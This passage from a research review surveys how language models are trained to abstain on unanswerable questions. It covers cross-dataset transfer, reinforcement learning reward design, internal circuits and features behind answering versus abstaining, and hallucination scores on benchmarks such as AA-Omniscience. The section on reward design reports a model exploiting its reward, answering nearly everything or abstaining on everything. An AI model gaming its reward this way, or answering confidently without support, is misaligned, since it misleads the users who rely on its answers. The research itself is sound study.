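The paper also mentions adding only the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0. If the answerable ones were left out, every SQuAD-style passage in training had an abstention label, and the model could have learned to associate the label with the style. Leaving out answerable questions about the same paragraphs would also remove much of the benefit of close matching. The unanswerable questions may not be very difficult either, since an earlier analysis by Yatskar, which Abdumalikov and colleagues cite, found them generally easy to detect.

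### From questions about dates to other datasets

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, tested transfer with both answerable and unanswerable questions. They trained on TimeQA, a dataset of long passages and questions about facts that change over time. It is also closely matched. The answer to who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1968 to 1974 is Pierre Fabre, but the same question about 1966 to 1967 has no answer. (GPT-4o answered "Pierre Fabre" to the second question too.)

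TimeQA has an easy version, which mostly uses explicit dates, and a hard version with vaguer expressions such as "early 1980s". Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on one version at a time, then tested them on 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, of which 1,531 were unanswerable. They report counts, which give these rates:

| Model | Training on TimeQA | Unsupported-answer rate | False-abstention rate | Difference in abstention |
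|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17% | 71% | 11 points |
| 1.5B | Supervised, easy | 31% | 45% | 23 points |
| 1.5B | Supervised, hard | 42% | 39% | 19 points |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement learning, easy | 99% | 0.3% | 0.4 points |
| 7B | None | 87% | 1% | 11 points |
| 7B | Supervised, easy | 31% | 22% | 47 points |
| 7B | Supervised, hard | 33% | 24% | 43 points |

(The last column is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.)

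Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to generalize to new datasets, but their counts for supervised training and SQuAD 2.0 are more encouraging. The 7B model became much more selective about when to abstain, although it also abstained on more than a fifth of the answerable questions. The 1.5B model abstained on fewer unanswerable questions after training than before, but its abstentions on answerable questions fell by more, so it had become better at choosing when to abstain.

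Transfer to multiple-choice questions was much weaker. Zhou and colleagues removed the correct option from 12 per cent of the questions in MMLU and in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. They removed a wrong option from the rest, which left those questions answerable. After supervised training on the easy version of TimeQA, the 7B model abstained on about 17 per cent of the unanswerable MMLU questions and 5 per cent of the answerable ones. For HellaSwag, the figures were about 14 and 8 per cent.

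TimeQA and SQuAD 2.0 both require a model to check a passage for a fact. When an exam question is missing its correct option, rejecting the other three requires enough knowledge of the subject. The supervised models seem to have learned to check passages, which helped little on questions without one.

### Why reinforcement learning did not transfer here

On the easy version of TimeQA, reinforcement learning raised the rate of correct abstention by 20 per cent compared with supervised training alone, and produced many more exact answers. (On the hard version, the model avoided abstaining.) The trained 1.5B model's unsupported-answer rate was 62 per cent and its false-abstention rate was 9 per cent. On SQuAD 2.0, however, the same training nearly eliminated abstention; for example, the model answered "Netherlands" when asked about the Bowl of Hygieia.

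The reward favoured answering. A correct abstention scored 1, but an exact answer scored 2, with 1 for the exact match and 1 for the overlap in wording. A partly right answer could still earn something for the overlap. Only 12.4 per cent of the training questions were unanswerable, so the model had few chances to learn when abstaining was worthwhile.

When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50 per cent, the model abstained on all 2,866 test questions. Their results help explain this. By the end of the original run, the model earned about 1.04 points on an average answerable question. If it answered everything in a balanced set at that level, it would average about 0.52 points per question, against 0.50 for always abstaining. Early in training, when its answers were worse, always abstaining would have been better. (The balanced set was also only about a quarter of the size of the original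 one, so the mixing ratio was not the only thing that changed.)

The difficulty of the training questions also mattered. A model trained with reinforcement learning on the easy version got 29.8 per cent of the hard questions exactly right, compared with 26.7 per cent for a model trained on the hard version. On the easy questions, the model trained on the hard version scored only 27.9 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for the one trained on the easy version. These scores combine answers and abstentions, but they suggest that harder training questions don't necessarily improve transfer. The small model may have succeeded too rarely on the hard set to learn much from the reward.

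### Labels based on the model's own answers

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, found better transfer with reinforcement learning when the reward depended on how consistently the model answered. They trained models on ParaRel, which has fill-in-the-blank questions about relations between things, and tested them on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the science exam questions in SciQ. The questions came without passages, so the models had to answer from memory.

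For each training question, the model gave ten answers and marked each one "sure" or "unsure". A second model then grouped the answers by meaning. An answer marked "sure" earned a reward if its group had at least five answers, and an answer marked "unsure" earned one if its group had fewer. Correct answers earned a separate reward. An and Xu counted "unsure" as abstention.

This method compares the label with each individual answer. R-tuning, in contrast, gives one label to the whole question. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with R-tuning for comparison, were:

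| Test | Right before training | Right after R-tuning | Right after An and Xu's method | Abstention F1, R-tuning | Abstention F1, An and Xu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 51.5 | 62.0 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| SciQ | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% | 51.4 | 53.3 |

R-tuning had the higher abstention score on ParaRel, but it made the model lose most of its right answers on the other datasets. This loss may not show up in the abstention score alone. On SciQ, the two methods' abstention scores were within two points of each other, but one method left the model with more than three times as many right answers as the other.

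An and Xu's scores do not give the two error rates directly, but together they limit each rate to a range. The R-tuned model abstained on 75 to 80 per cent of the ParaRel questions that the original model had got wrong, and on 73 to 84 per cent of those in TriviaQA, the new dataset. Abstention on unknown questions therefore seems to transfer well. However, the R-tuned model also abstained on at least 51 per cent of the TriviaQA questions that the original model had got right, compared with 14 to 24 per cent on ParaRel.

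With An and Xu's method, the model's false-abstention rate on TriviaQA was 5 to 27 per cent, and it abstained on only 50 to 61 per cent of the questions the original model had got wrong. It was therefore more selective about when to abstain than the R-tuned model, but it gave more wrong answers. This may be better for a general assistant, though not where mistakes have serious consequences.

Without the reward for correct answers, the model abstained on almost every question, because giving scattered wrong answers marked "unsure" was an easy way to earn the confidence reward. Like Ellinger and Groh's targets, the confidence reward handles consistent mistakes badly, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is rewarded for saying "sure".

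### Supervised or reinforcement learning

An and Xu also compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same data, labelled according to how much the meanings of the model's answers varied. On TriviaQA, Llama got 24.0 per cent of questions right after supervised training and 47.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. Its abstention F1 score was also higher after reinforcement learning, at 60.2 compared with 50.7.

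This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' finding that only supervised training transferred. The type of training probably doesn't explain the conflict, because the experiments differed in several other ways. An and Xu's labels depended on the model's own uncertainty, while Zhou and colleagues' depended on the passage. Llama couldn't answer about half of the ParaRel test questions, so the share of its training examples that called for abstention was probably much higher than the 12.4 per cent in TimeQA. The tests also required different skills, since a model can be good at judging its memory without being good at checking a passage.

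### The same judgement on four reading datasets

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) treated the decision to abstain as a separate task from answering. After each passage and question, they asked the model to reply 1 if the passage contained enough information to answer the question and 2 if it did not. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make this judgement on one of four datasets, then tested it on all four: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, and two versions of MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts.

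Luo and colleagues tried two forms of training that left the model's original parameters unchanged: a probe, which was a small network that alters the model's internal activations, and a low-rank adapter. Each was trained on 2,000 examples from a single dataset. They report only overall accuracy, but because half the questions in every test set were unanswerable, the difference between the abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions can be calculated from it. An accuracy of 80 per cent, for example, means a difference of 2 × 80 − 100 = 60 points, and the rates of the two errors, answering unanswerable questions and abstaining on answerable ones, add up to 40 points.

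| Method | Accuracy, same dataset | Difference in abstention | Accuracy, other datasets | Difference in abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the original model | 71.3% | 43 points | – | – |
| Probe | 84.2% | 68 points | 67.8% | 36 points |
| Adapter | 91.2% | 82 points | 68.9% | 38 points |

Both forms of training helped on the dataset used for training, but on the other datasets the trained models did slightly worse on average than the original model did when simply asked. Two smaller Qwen models and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, although in some cases the average on other datasets was about equal to the original model's or slightly above it. A fixed readout of the model's internal activations lost only 2.3 points when moved to a new dataset.

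The comparison somewhat favours the readout. Luo and colleagues reset its threshold to the median score on each new dataset, so that half the questions fell on each side. This needs no labels, but it relies on knowing that half the questions are unanswerable. The trained models had no such adjustment, so some of the accuracy they lost on a new dataset could come from abstaining too often or too rarely, even if they could still partly distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

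The average also hides large differences between training sets. These are the adapter's results:

| Training dataset | Accuracy, same dataset | Average accuracy, other three |
|---|---|---|
| RepLiQA | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| MuSiQue, curated | 94.2% | 64.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.2% | 68.0% |
| MuSiQue, full | 81.6% | 80.9% |

The adapter transferred best from the full version of MuSiQue, the dataset on which it scored lowest. A likely reason is that a nearly perfect score on a dataset can come from clues specific to it, such as how its unanswerable questions were made. Without such clues, the model has to compare the question with the passage. This is tentative because there are only four datasets, and the averages aren't strictly comparable because each covers a different set of tests. The probe also transferred best from the full version of MuSiQue, but the other three datasets did not fall in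 the same order.

Training on SQuAD 2.0 transferred less well here than in Abdumalikov and colleagues' experiment. The adapter trained on it was right 75.6 per cent of the time on RepLiQA, compared with 87.0 per cent from asking the original model. On the curated version of MuSiQue, it improved accuracy from 58.9 to 69.4 per cent. The main difference between the experiments is that this one penalized false abstentions. Abdumalikov and colleagues also used a more varied training set, which mixed SQuAD 2.0 with other questions.

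Variety in the training data may well help, because a clue from one dataset is less reliable when the data include several others. But none of these experiments varied the number of datasets while keeping the number and difficulty of the examples the same. Abdumalikov and colleagues added a new source and more closely matched questions at the same time, so either change could explain their improvement.

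### New confidence thresholds

A developer might also want a model to be more cautious in some settings than others, for example to answer more readily in a quiz than in a medical setting. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes an attempt to train Qwen3-14B to do this. The prompt included a confidence threshold τ. A correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and abstaining 0, so answering scored better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above τ. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 on TriviaQA. The tests used 0.65 and 0.85, on new questions from TriviaQA and on Natural Questions.

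The researchers compared this with a method that leaves the original model unchanged. The model gives its best answer, and a separately trained adapter, called a selector, estimates the chance that it is correct. A program withholds the answer if the estimate is not above τ. A simpler filter uses the original model's own judgement of its answer, adjusted on 500 TriviaQA questions. Averaged over both test thresholds, the results were:

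| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: abstained | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong | Natural Questions: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% | 14.8% | 42.3% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 90.0% |
| Filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | 3.9% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| Selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 90.5% |

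Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious on both datasets, but the model barely responded to the threshold stated in the prompt. When this threshold, τ, rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a control run where the stated threshold varied but the reward always used 0.75, so there is no sign that matching the reward to the threshold taught the model to follow it.

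One possible reason is that the algorithm compares each response only with other responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The threshold directly affects training only when the responses to a question include both answers and abstentions.

With the selector, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell from about 41 per cent at a threshold of 0.65 to 21 per cent at 0.85. The program applies the threshold to the estimate, so changing the threshold requires no further training. The quality of the estimate still matters. The filter, for example, released 40.2 per cent of the answers at 0.65 but only two of 2,000 at 0.85.

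The selector still withheld many correct answers. A filter without the adjustment released more of the same answers, and comparing the two gives limits on the selector's error rates. On TriviaQA, the selector withheld at least 42 per cent of the correct answers and released at most 18 per cent of the wrong ones. On Natural Questions, the new dataset, the corresponding limits were 64 and 12 per cent. The selector withheld a larger share of answers there, including correct ones.

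Even so, the system wasn't cautious enough for the thresholds. On Natural Questions, 54 per cent of the answers it released at 0.65 were right, and 66 per cent at 0.85. Both figures are below their thresholds, so by this scoring rule the system would have done better by abstaining on everything. Some of the shortfall comes from strict grading, which marked answers wrong if they didn't match the wording of a reference answer. A partial human review raised the average score from −0.012 to −0.004, but it remained negative.

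## What happens inside a model that answers anyway

In *You Only Pass Once*, a readout of a model's internal activations worked almost as well on new datasets as on the one used to build it. This suggests a model can hold information about whether a question has an answer even when its reply doesn't reflect it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that turn this information into a decision to answer or abstain.

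They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions, half of them unanswerable, came from three benchmarks, with 1,000 from each. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events. In SQuAD 2.0, the passage doesn't contain the answer. In MuSiQue, one of the documents needed for the answer is missing.

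### The margin between answering and abstaining

Before a model writes anything, it gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Nguyen and colleagues split the vocabulary into two sets. The abstaining set has 17 tokens that usually begin a reply such as "I don't know" or "Unfortunately, I don't have enough information", and the answering set has all the others. The margin for a question x is

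Δ(x) = highest logit in the answering set − highest logit in the abstaining set.

If Δ is positive, the model favours answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, so its top answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as its top abstaining token.

Under greedy decoding, the sign of the margin determines which set the first token comes from. The sign also matched the full reply in 97.6 per cent of cases. In most of the exceptions, the reply started with an answer and then retracted it.

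Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the margin separates the two kinds of question using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC averaged 0.811 over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. The network calculates the margin from its final internal state, so that state must contain at least as much information about answerability as the margin does.

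Even so, the margin was on the answering side for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. The opposite error was about as common, with the margin on the abstaining side for 29 per cent of the answerable questions when the paper's detailed results are averaged. On MuSiQue, the models favoured answering only 10 per cent of the unanswerable questions but favoured abstaining on 42 per cent of the answerable ones. A general bias towards answering can't explain both kinds of error.

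### Finding the components that matter

A language model's layers contain two main kinds of component: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information already at the current position. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the network calculates the logits from the final total. The margin can therefore be written as a sum:

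Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ v_k(x).

Here v_k(x) is the contribution of component k, and κ(x) covers the few terms that don't come from any component. A positive contribution pushes the model towards answering, and a negative one towards abstaining. The formula treats the network's final rescaling step as fixed, which is a standard simplification. It also leaves out each component's influence on later components.

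To find out which components the decision depends on, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each one, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. The method has five steps:

1. Make a shortlist of 72 to 87 components per model whose average contributions differ most between answerable and unanswerable questions.
2. Freeze the model and adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
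3. Continue with added pressure to open every gate, and note which ones stay closed.
4. Return to the result of step 2, add pressure to close every gate, and note which ones stay open.
5. Repeat this from ten random starting points and keep the components that have the same role in at least eight.

The components they kept make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit. It has 16 to 64 components, depending on the model, and its median share of the total is 5.2 per cent. About a quarter are MLPs. In the three models they checked, a shortlist four times as long added no more than two components of either type, so the circuit isn't small just because the shortlist was short. The circuit's contributions alone gave the margin the right sign on 88 per cent of test questions, and most of the exceptions had a margin close to zero.

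### Early answering and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that support for answering builds up in the earlier layers and that later components often correct it too weakly. The best evidence comes from adding up the contributions to this support through the network on unanswerable questions. The total rises through the first 80 per cent of the layers whether the model eventually answers or abstains. It then falls sharply below zero if the model abstains. If the model answers, the total keeps rising until about 90 per cent of the way through and then falls too little.

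They also label components "commitment-promoting" if their gates stay open in step 4 and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stay closed in step 3. In all ten models, commitment-promoting components outnumber abstention-promoting ones in the first 60 per cent of the layers. But the difference in average depth between the two types can be small. In Gemma 3 4B, it is only 2 per cent of the network's depth.

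These names are misleading. A component's label depends on whether its contribution is larger on answerable or unanswerable questions, and the direction in which it pushes the margin doesn't matter. The first example below is from the paper, and the second follows from the same rule:

| Contribution, answerable | Contribution, unanswerable | Label | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting | Favours answering on both |
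| 0 | −3 | Commitment-promoting | Favours abstaining on unanswerable questions only |

This could explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7 per cent of test questions changed from abstention to an answer, and only 3.4 per cent changed the other way. The AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. Many of the components labelled commitment-promoting were probably producing correct abstentions. Removing the abstention-promoting components lowered the AUROC by only 0.03, although it also changed more abstentions to answers than answers to abstentions.

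They also tried making the components stronger:

| Components amplified | Unsupported answers | False abstentions | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% | 61.6 |
| Commitment-promoting, three times | 41.8% | 21.0% | 62.8 |
| Abstention-promoting, three times | 19.7% | 41.5% | 61.2 |

The components affect the decision in the expected direction here, but amplifying them only replaces one kind of error with the other. The model answers more or less often without getting better at choosing when to answer.

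At much higher amplification, 10 to 1,000 times, strengthening the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated false abstentions, but strengthening the corrective components never eliminated unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the corrective components are inherently weaker. However, a component amplified this much overwhelms nearly everything else in the network, including the information about the question, so the test is little evidence of how the components normally operate.

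### A decision rule trained on the circuit

If the network holds useful information that its final margin doesn't fully reflect, a separate program might make better decisions by reading the components directly. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question is answerable, and to abstain when the predicted probability is too low. The small network made the right decision on 81.4 per cent of test questions, compared with 69.2 per cent for the sign of the margin.

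The choice of components matters, because a network trained on the same number of random components was right only 69.4 per cent of the time. A simple weighted sum of the circuit's contributions gained 10.6 points, so most of the improvement doesn't require a complicated rule. HaMI, an existing method that uses the model's full internal states, reached 79.2 per cent.

The paper reports accuracy and false abstentions, and the unsupported-answer rates below follow from them:

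| Benchmark | Unsupported answers, margin | Unsupported answers, trained rule | False abstentions, margin | False abstentions, trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

Most of the gain comes from fewer false abstentions. The rule greatly reduced unsupported answers on KUQ, hardly changed them on SQuAD 2.0 and more than doubled them on MuSiQue. A developer who mainly wants to prevent invented answers would therefore gain much less than the overall figure suggests.

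Some of the improvement may also come from a better threshold, since the trained rule's threshold was set on validation data and the margin's was always zero. But the average AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so the trained rule did separate the two kinds of question better.

Without further training, the rule raised average accuracy from 67 to 76 per cent on SelfAware and from 87 to 92 per cent on HotpotQA. These averages include two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, for which Nguyen and colleagues found a new circuit and trained a new rule on the original three benchmarks. Although the datasets were new, their questions were fairly similar to those in the original benchmarks. SelfAware resembles KUQ, and HotpotQA, like MuSiQue, requires facts from several documents.

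The paper's two worked examples raise doubts about the labels as well as the circuit. In one, a passage says that many of Labour's key figures were not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asks whose key figures did return. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The paper counts this as an unsupported answer, but it could also be read as correcting the question's false premise, which Wen and colleagues' survey would count as abstention. The circuit's contributions came to −5.22 while the full margin was +1.37, so components outside the circuit must have added about 6.6 towards answering, which decided the outcome.

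The question in the other example was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered that they could. KUQ classifies this as an open research question, but many readers would find a cautious "yes" reasonable. A single MLP contributed +8.27 to the margin of +7.94. The trained rule abstained on both questions.

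### Recognizing a name

Nguyen and colleagues used unanswerable questions, but a stranger's birthday has an answer that the model doesn't know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B for internal signals that mark a name as known or unknown.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest. They read the model's internal state at the end of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the state down into a small number of active features from a large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space.

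For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, for all four kinds of entity. The features that separated the two most clearly were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and another responded to the real versions of those names. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often.

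Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model and then tested them in the chat version. Adding the unknown-name direction to the internal state of Gemma 2 2B made it abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding this direction could also make the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made the model abstain slightly less often, and in one case the model invented facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, after previously abstaining. Effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama were similar but weaker.

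These changes were about twice the size of the internal state itself, so a strong effect isn't surprising, but adding random features at the same strength provides a comparison. In the opposite intervention, Ferrando and colleagues changed the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, and abstention fell sharply.

Name recognition could control abstention in two simple ways. The model might abstain by default unless a familiar name suppresses that response, or answer by default unless an unfamiliar name stops it. The results for Gemma 2 2B fit the second account somewhat better, because blocking the unknown-name signal had a much larger effect than adding the known-name signal. But they don't settle the question, since the unknown-name signal could itself be a default that familiar names switch off.

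In either case, the model can make something up when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. For example, it may have seen an author's name on many papers without learning the author's birthday. The familiar name would then make the model more likely to answer, but it would have only a typical date to give. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which misfiring name recognition led to invented answers. Ferrando and colleagues' main experiments don't test this case well, because they excluded names the model knew only a little about.

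The unknown-name direction also affects how the model recalls facts. In Gemma 2, certain attention heads in the later layers carry information about an attribute from the end of the name to the point where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name made them attend less to that name too, so the same signal can both make the model more likely to abstain and interfere with recall.

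A model needs more than a familiar name to answer. In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues excluded abstentions and looked for features that predicted errors in the remaining answers. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, they found one that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The feature was active just before the answer, and in ordinary text it responded to statements that, for example, the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model had therefore represented some uncertainty about these questions and answered anyway.

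### Confidence and the choice to abstain

A signal that predicts errors may not influence the model's reply. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain. They turned factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model.

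Kumaran and colleagues first had the models answer questions with four options and no way to abstain. They measured confidence from the probability a model gave its chosen option, using separate questions to adjust this measure so that it matched accuracy more closely. They then asked the same questions again, adding a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

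GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its later abstentions much better than question difficulty or wording did. It abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77 per cent, and a 10-point increase in confidence reduced the chance of abstention by about 12 points. The study measured confidence before offering abstention as a fifth option, so that option can't have influenced the measurement.

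The decisions were not very accurate, however. With the option to abstain, GPT-4o's right answers fell by about 34 points, from 63.7 to 30.0 per cent of all questions, while its wrong answers fell by only about 23 points, from 36.3 to 13.4 per cent.

For a causal test, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal state of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it was less confident, all answered correctly, and subtracted the average internal state of the second group from that of the first. Adding or subtracting this difference on 500 other questions gave these results:

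| Intervention | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest reduction in confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| Strongest increase in confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy on the questions it answered. Without intervention, the model abstained on 28.2 per cent.)

The intervention changed abstention by almost 60 points, even though it was at most 6 per cent of the size of the internal state. But the direction labelled "confidence" may represent a preference for answering over abstaining, in addition to or instead of confidence that the answer is right, because Kumaran and colleagues picked the two groups of questions using the confidence in the best answer minus the confidence in the abstention option.

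Their statistical analysis attributes 67 per cent of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to answering, and 26 per cent to a change in how the model uses its confidence. The first figure doesn't show what caused the shift. Under greedy decoding, the model abstains when the fifth option has the highest probability, so moving probability away from that option will reduce abstention whatever the cause.

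They also examined the model's internal state just before it answered, when it had read the options but could not abstain. A linear readout of this state explained 58 per cent of the variation in confidence measured from probabilities, and 39 per cent for the confidence the model reported when asked to assess its answer. Each measure of confidence helped to predict abstention independently of the other. But a readout of the same state only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59). Even if confidence controls abstention, a model will still answer when it is confidently wrong.

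In a final experiment, the prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, whereas reinforcement learning had made Qwen3-14B more cautious without making it follow the threshold. GPT-4o was still far more cautious than the rule required. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46 per cent. Gemma rarely abstained with the original prompt, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

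### From training data to internal signals

None of these three studies varied the share of unanswerable examples in training, so the connection between that share and the internal mechanisms is an inference. Ferrando and colleagues come closest to testing it by comparing a base model with its chat version. The base model already had features that distinguished known names from unknown ones, and those features affected whether the chat version declined to answer. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism, and note that Google included examples of refusal in Gemma 2's fine-tuning data to reduce hallucination.

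This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that labelling unknown questions with "I don't know" made a model selective about when it gave that answer, while labelling random questions did not. A signal of unfamiliarity helps predict the label only if the labelled questions are the unknown ones, so training should strengthen the signal's effect on the reply only in that case.

A direct test would repeat the gating and steering experiments on copies of one model trained with different mixing ratios, such as those Song and colleagues trained on 0 to 50 per cent unanswerable problems. If a higher ratio only makes a model more reluctant to answer, the margins on answerable and unanswerable questions should both fall, with little change in AUROC. If it strengthens the connection between the internal signal and the reply, the margins should move further apart and the AUROC should rise. Training several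 copies at the same ratio but with the abstention labels placed differently would show whether the number of labels or their placement causes the change.

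## How released models behave and how tests score them

Developers of commercial assistants rarely publish what share of their training questions called for abstention, so outsiders have to judge these models by their answers to test questions. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for "I don't know". The original had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. The models answer from memory, without web search. Every question has an answer, so the test covers questions whose answers a model lacks but not unanswerable ones.

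### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

Besides accuracy, the company publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator is every question the model did not get right. A rate of 70 per cent therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to 70 per cent of those questions and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. It doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the model's answers are false.

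Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, shows how far the two measures can diverge. It answered 67.2 per cent of the original questions correctly, the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured, but its hallucination rate was 72.6 per cent. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 672 right answers, 238 wrong ones, and 90 abstentions or partial answers. The 238 wrong answers are 72.6 per cent of the 328 questions it didn't get right, but only 26 per cent of its right and wrong answers together. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, gave 654 right answers and 220 wrong ones. Fable 5.1 gave 18 more of each, so the net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, stayed at 43.

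On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 again had the highest accuracy, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

(Artificial Analysis gives both net scores, Fable's accuracy and Carbon's hallucination rate. The other figures follow from these and are approximate because of rounding.)

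Out of 100 questions, Fable gets about 9 more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns one point, Carbon scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that abstains on everything has a rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older questions, at 1 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest on version 1.1, at 4 per cent, but its net score was too low for the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon led on net score, not hallucination rate.

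### Changes from one model to the next

When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Gemini 3 Pro Preview then took the lead with 13. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives its accuracy as 54 per cent and its hallucination rate as 88 per cent, so it got about 40 per cent of the questions wrong. (The article describes the rate as a share of all answers, which can't be right, because 54 per cent accuracy leaves at most 46 per cent wrong.)

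Wrong answers from Google's leading model fell from about 40 per cent to about 5 per cent, while accuracy rose by only about 5 points. The earlier and later models took different versions of the test, but most of the drop in wrong answers seems to come from abstaining more often.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50 per cent, although its overall score was 7 points higher than that of Opus 4.8. Rates varied even more among large open-weight models. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, relayed rates of 28 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 94 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

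Scores from different months are only roughly comparable. The blog gives 48 per cent for Claude Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis' September figures give 63.6 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading in August, which may explain some of the difference.

### Abstentions on SimpleQA

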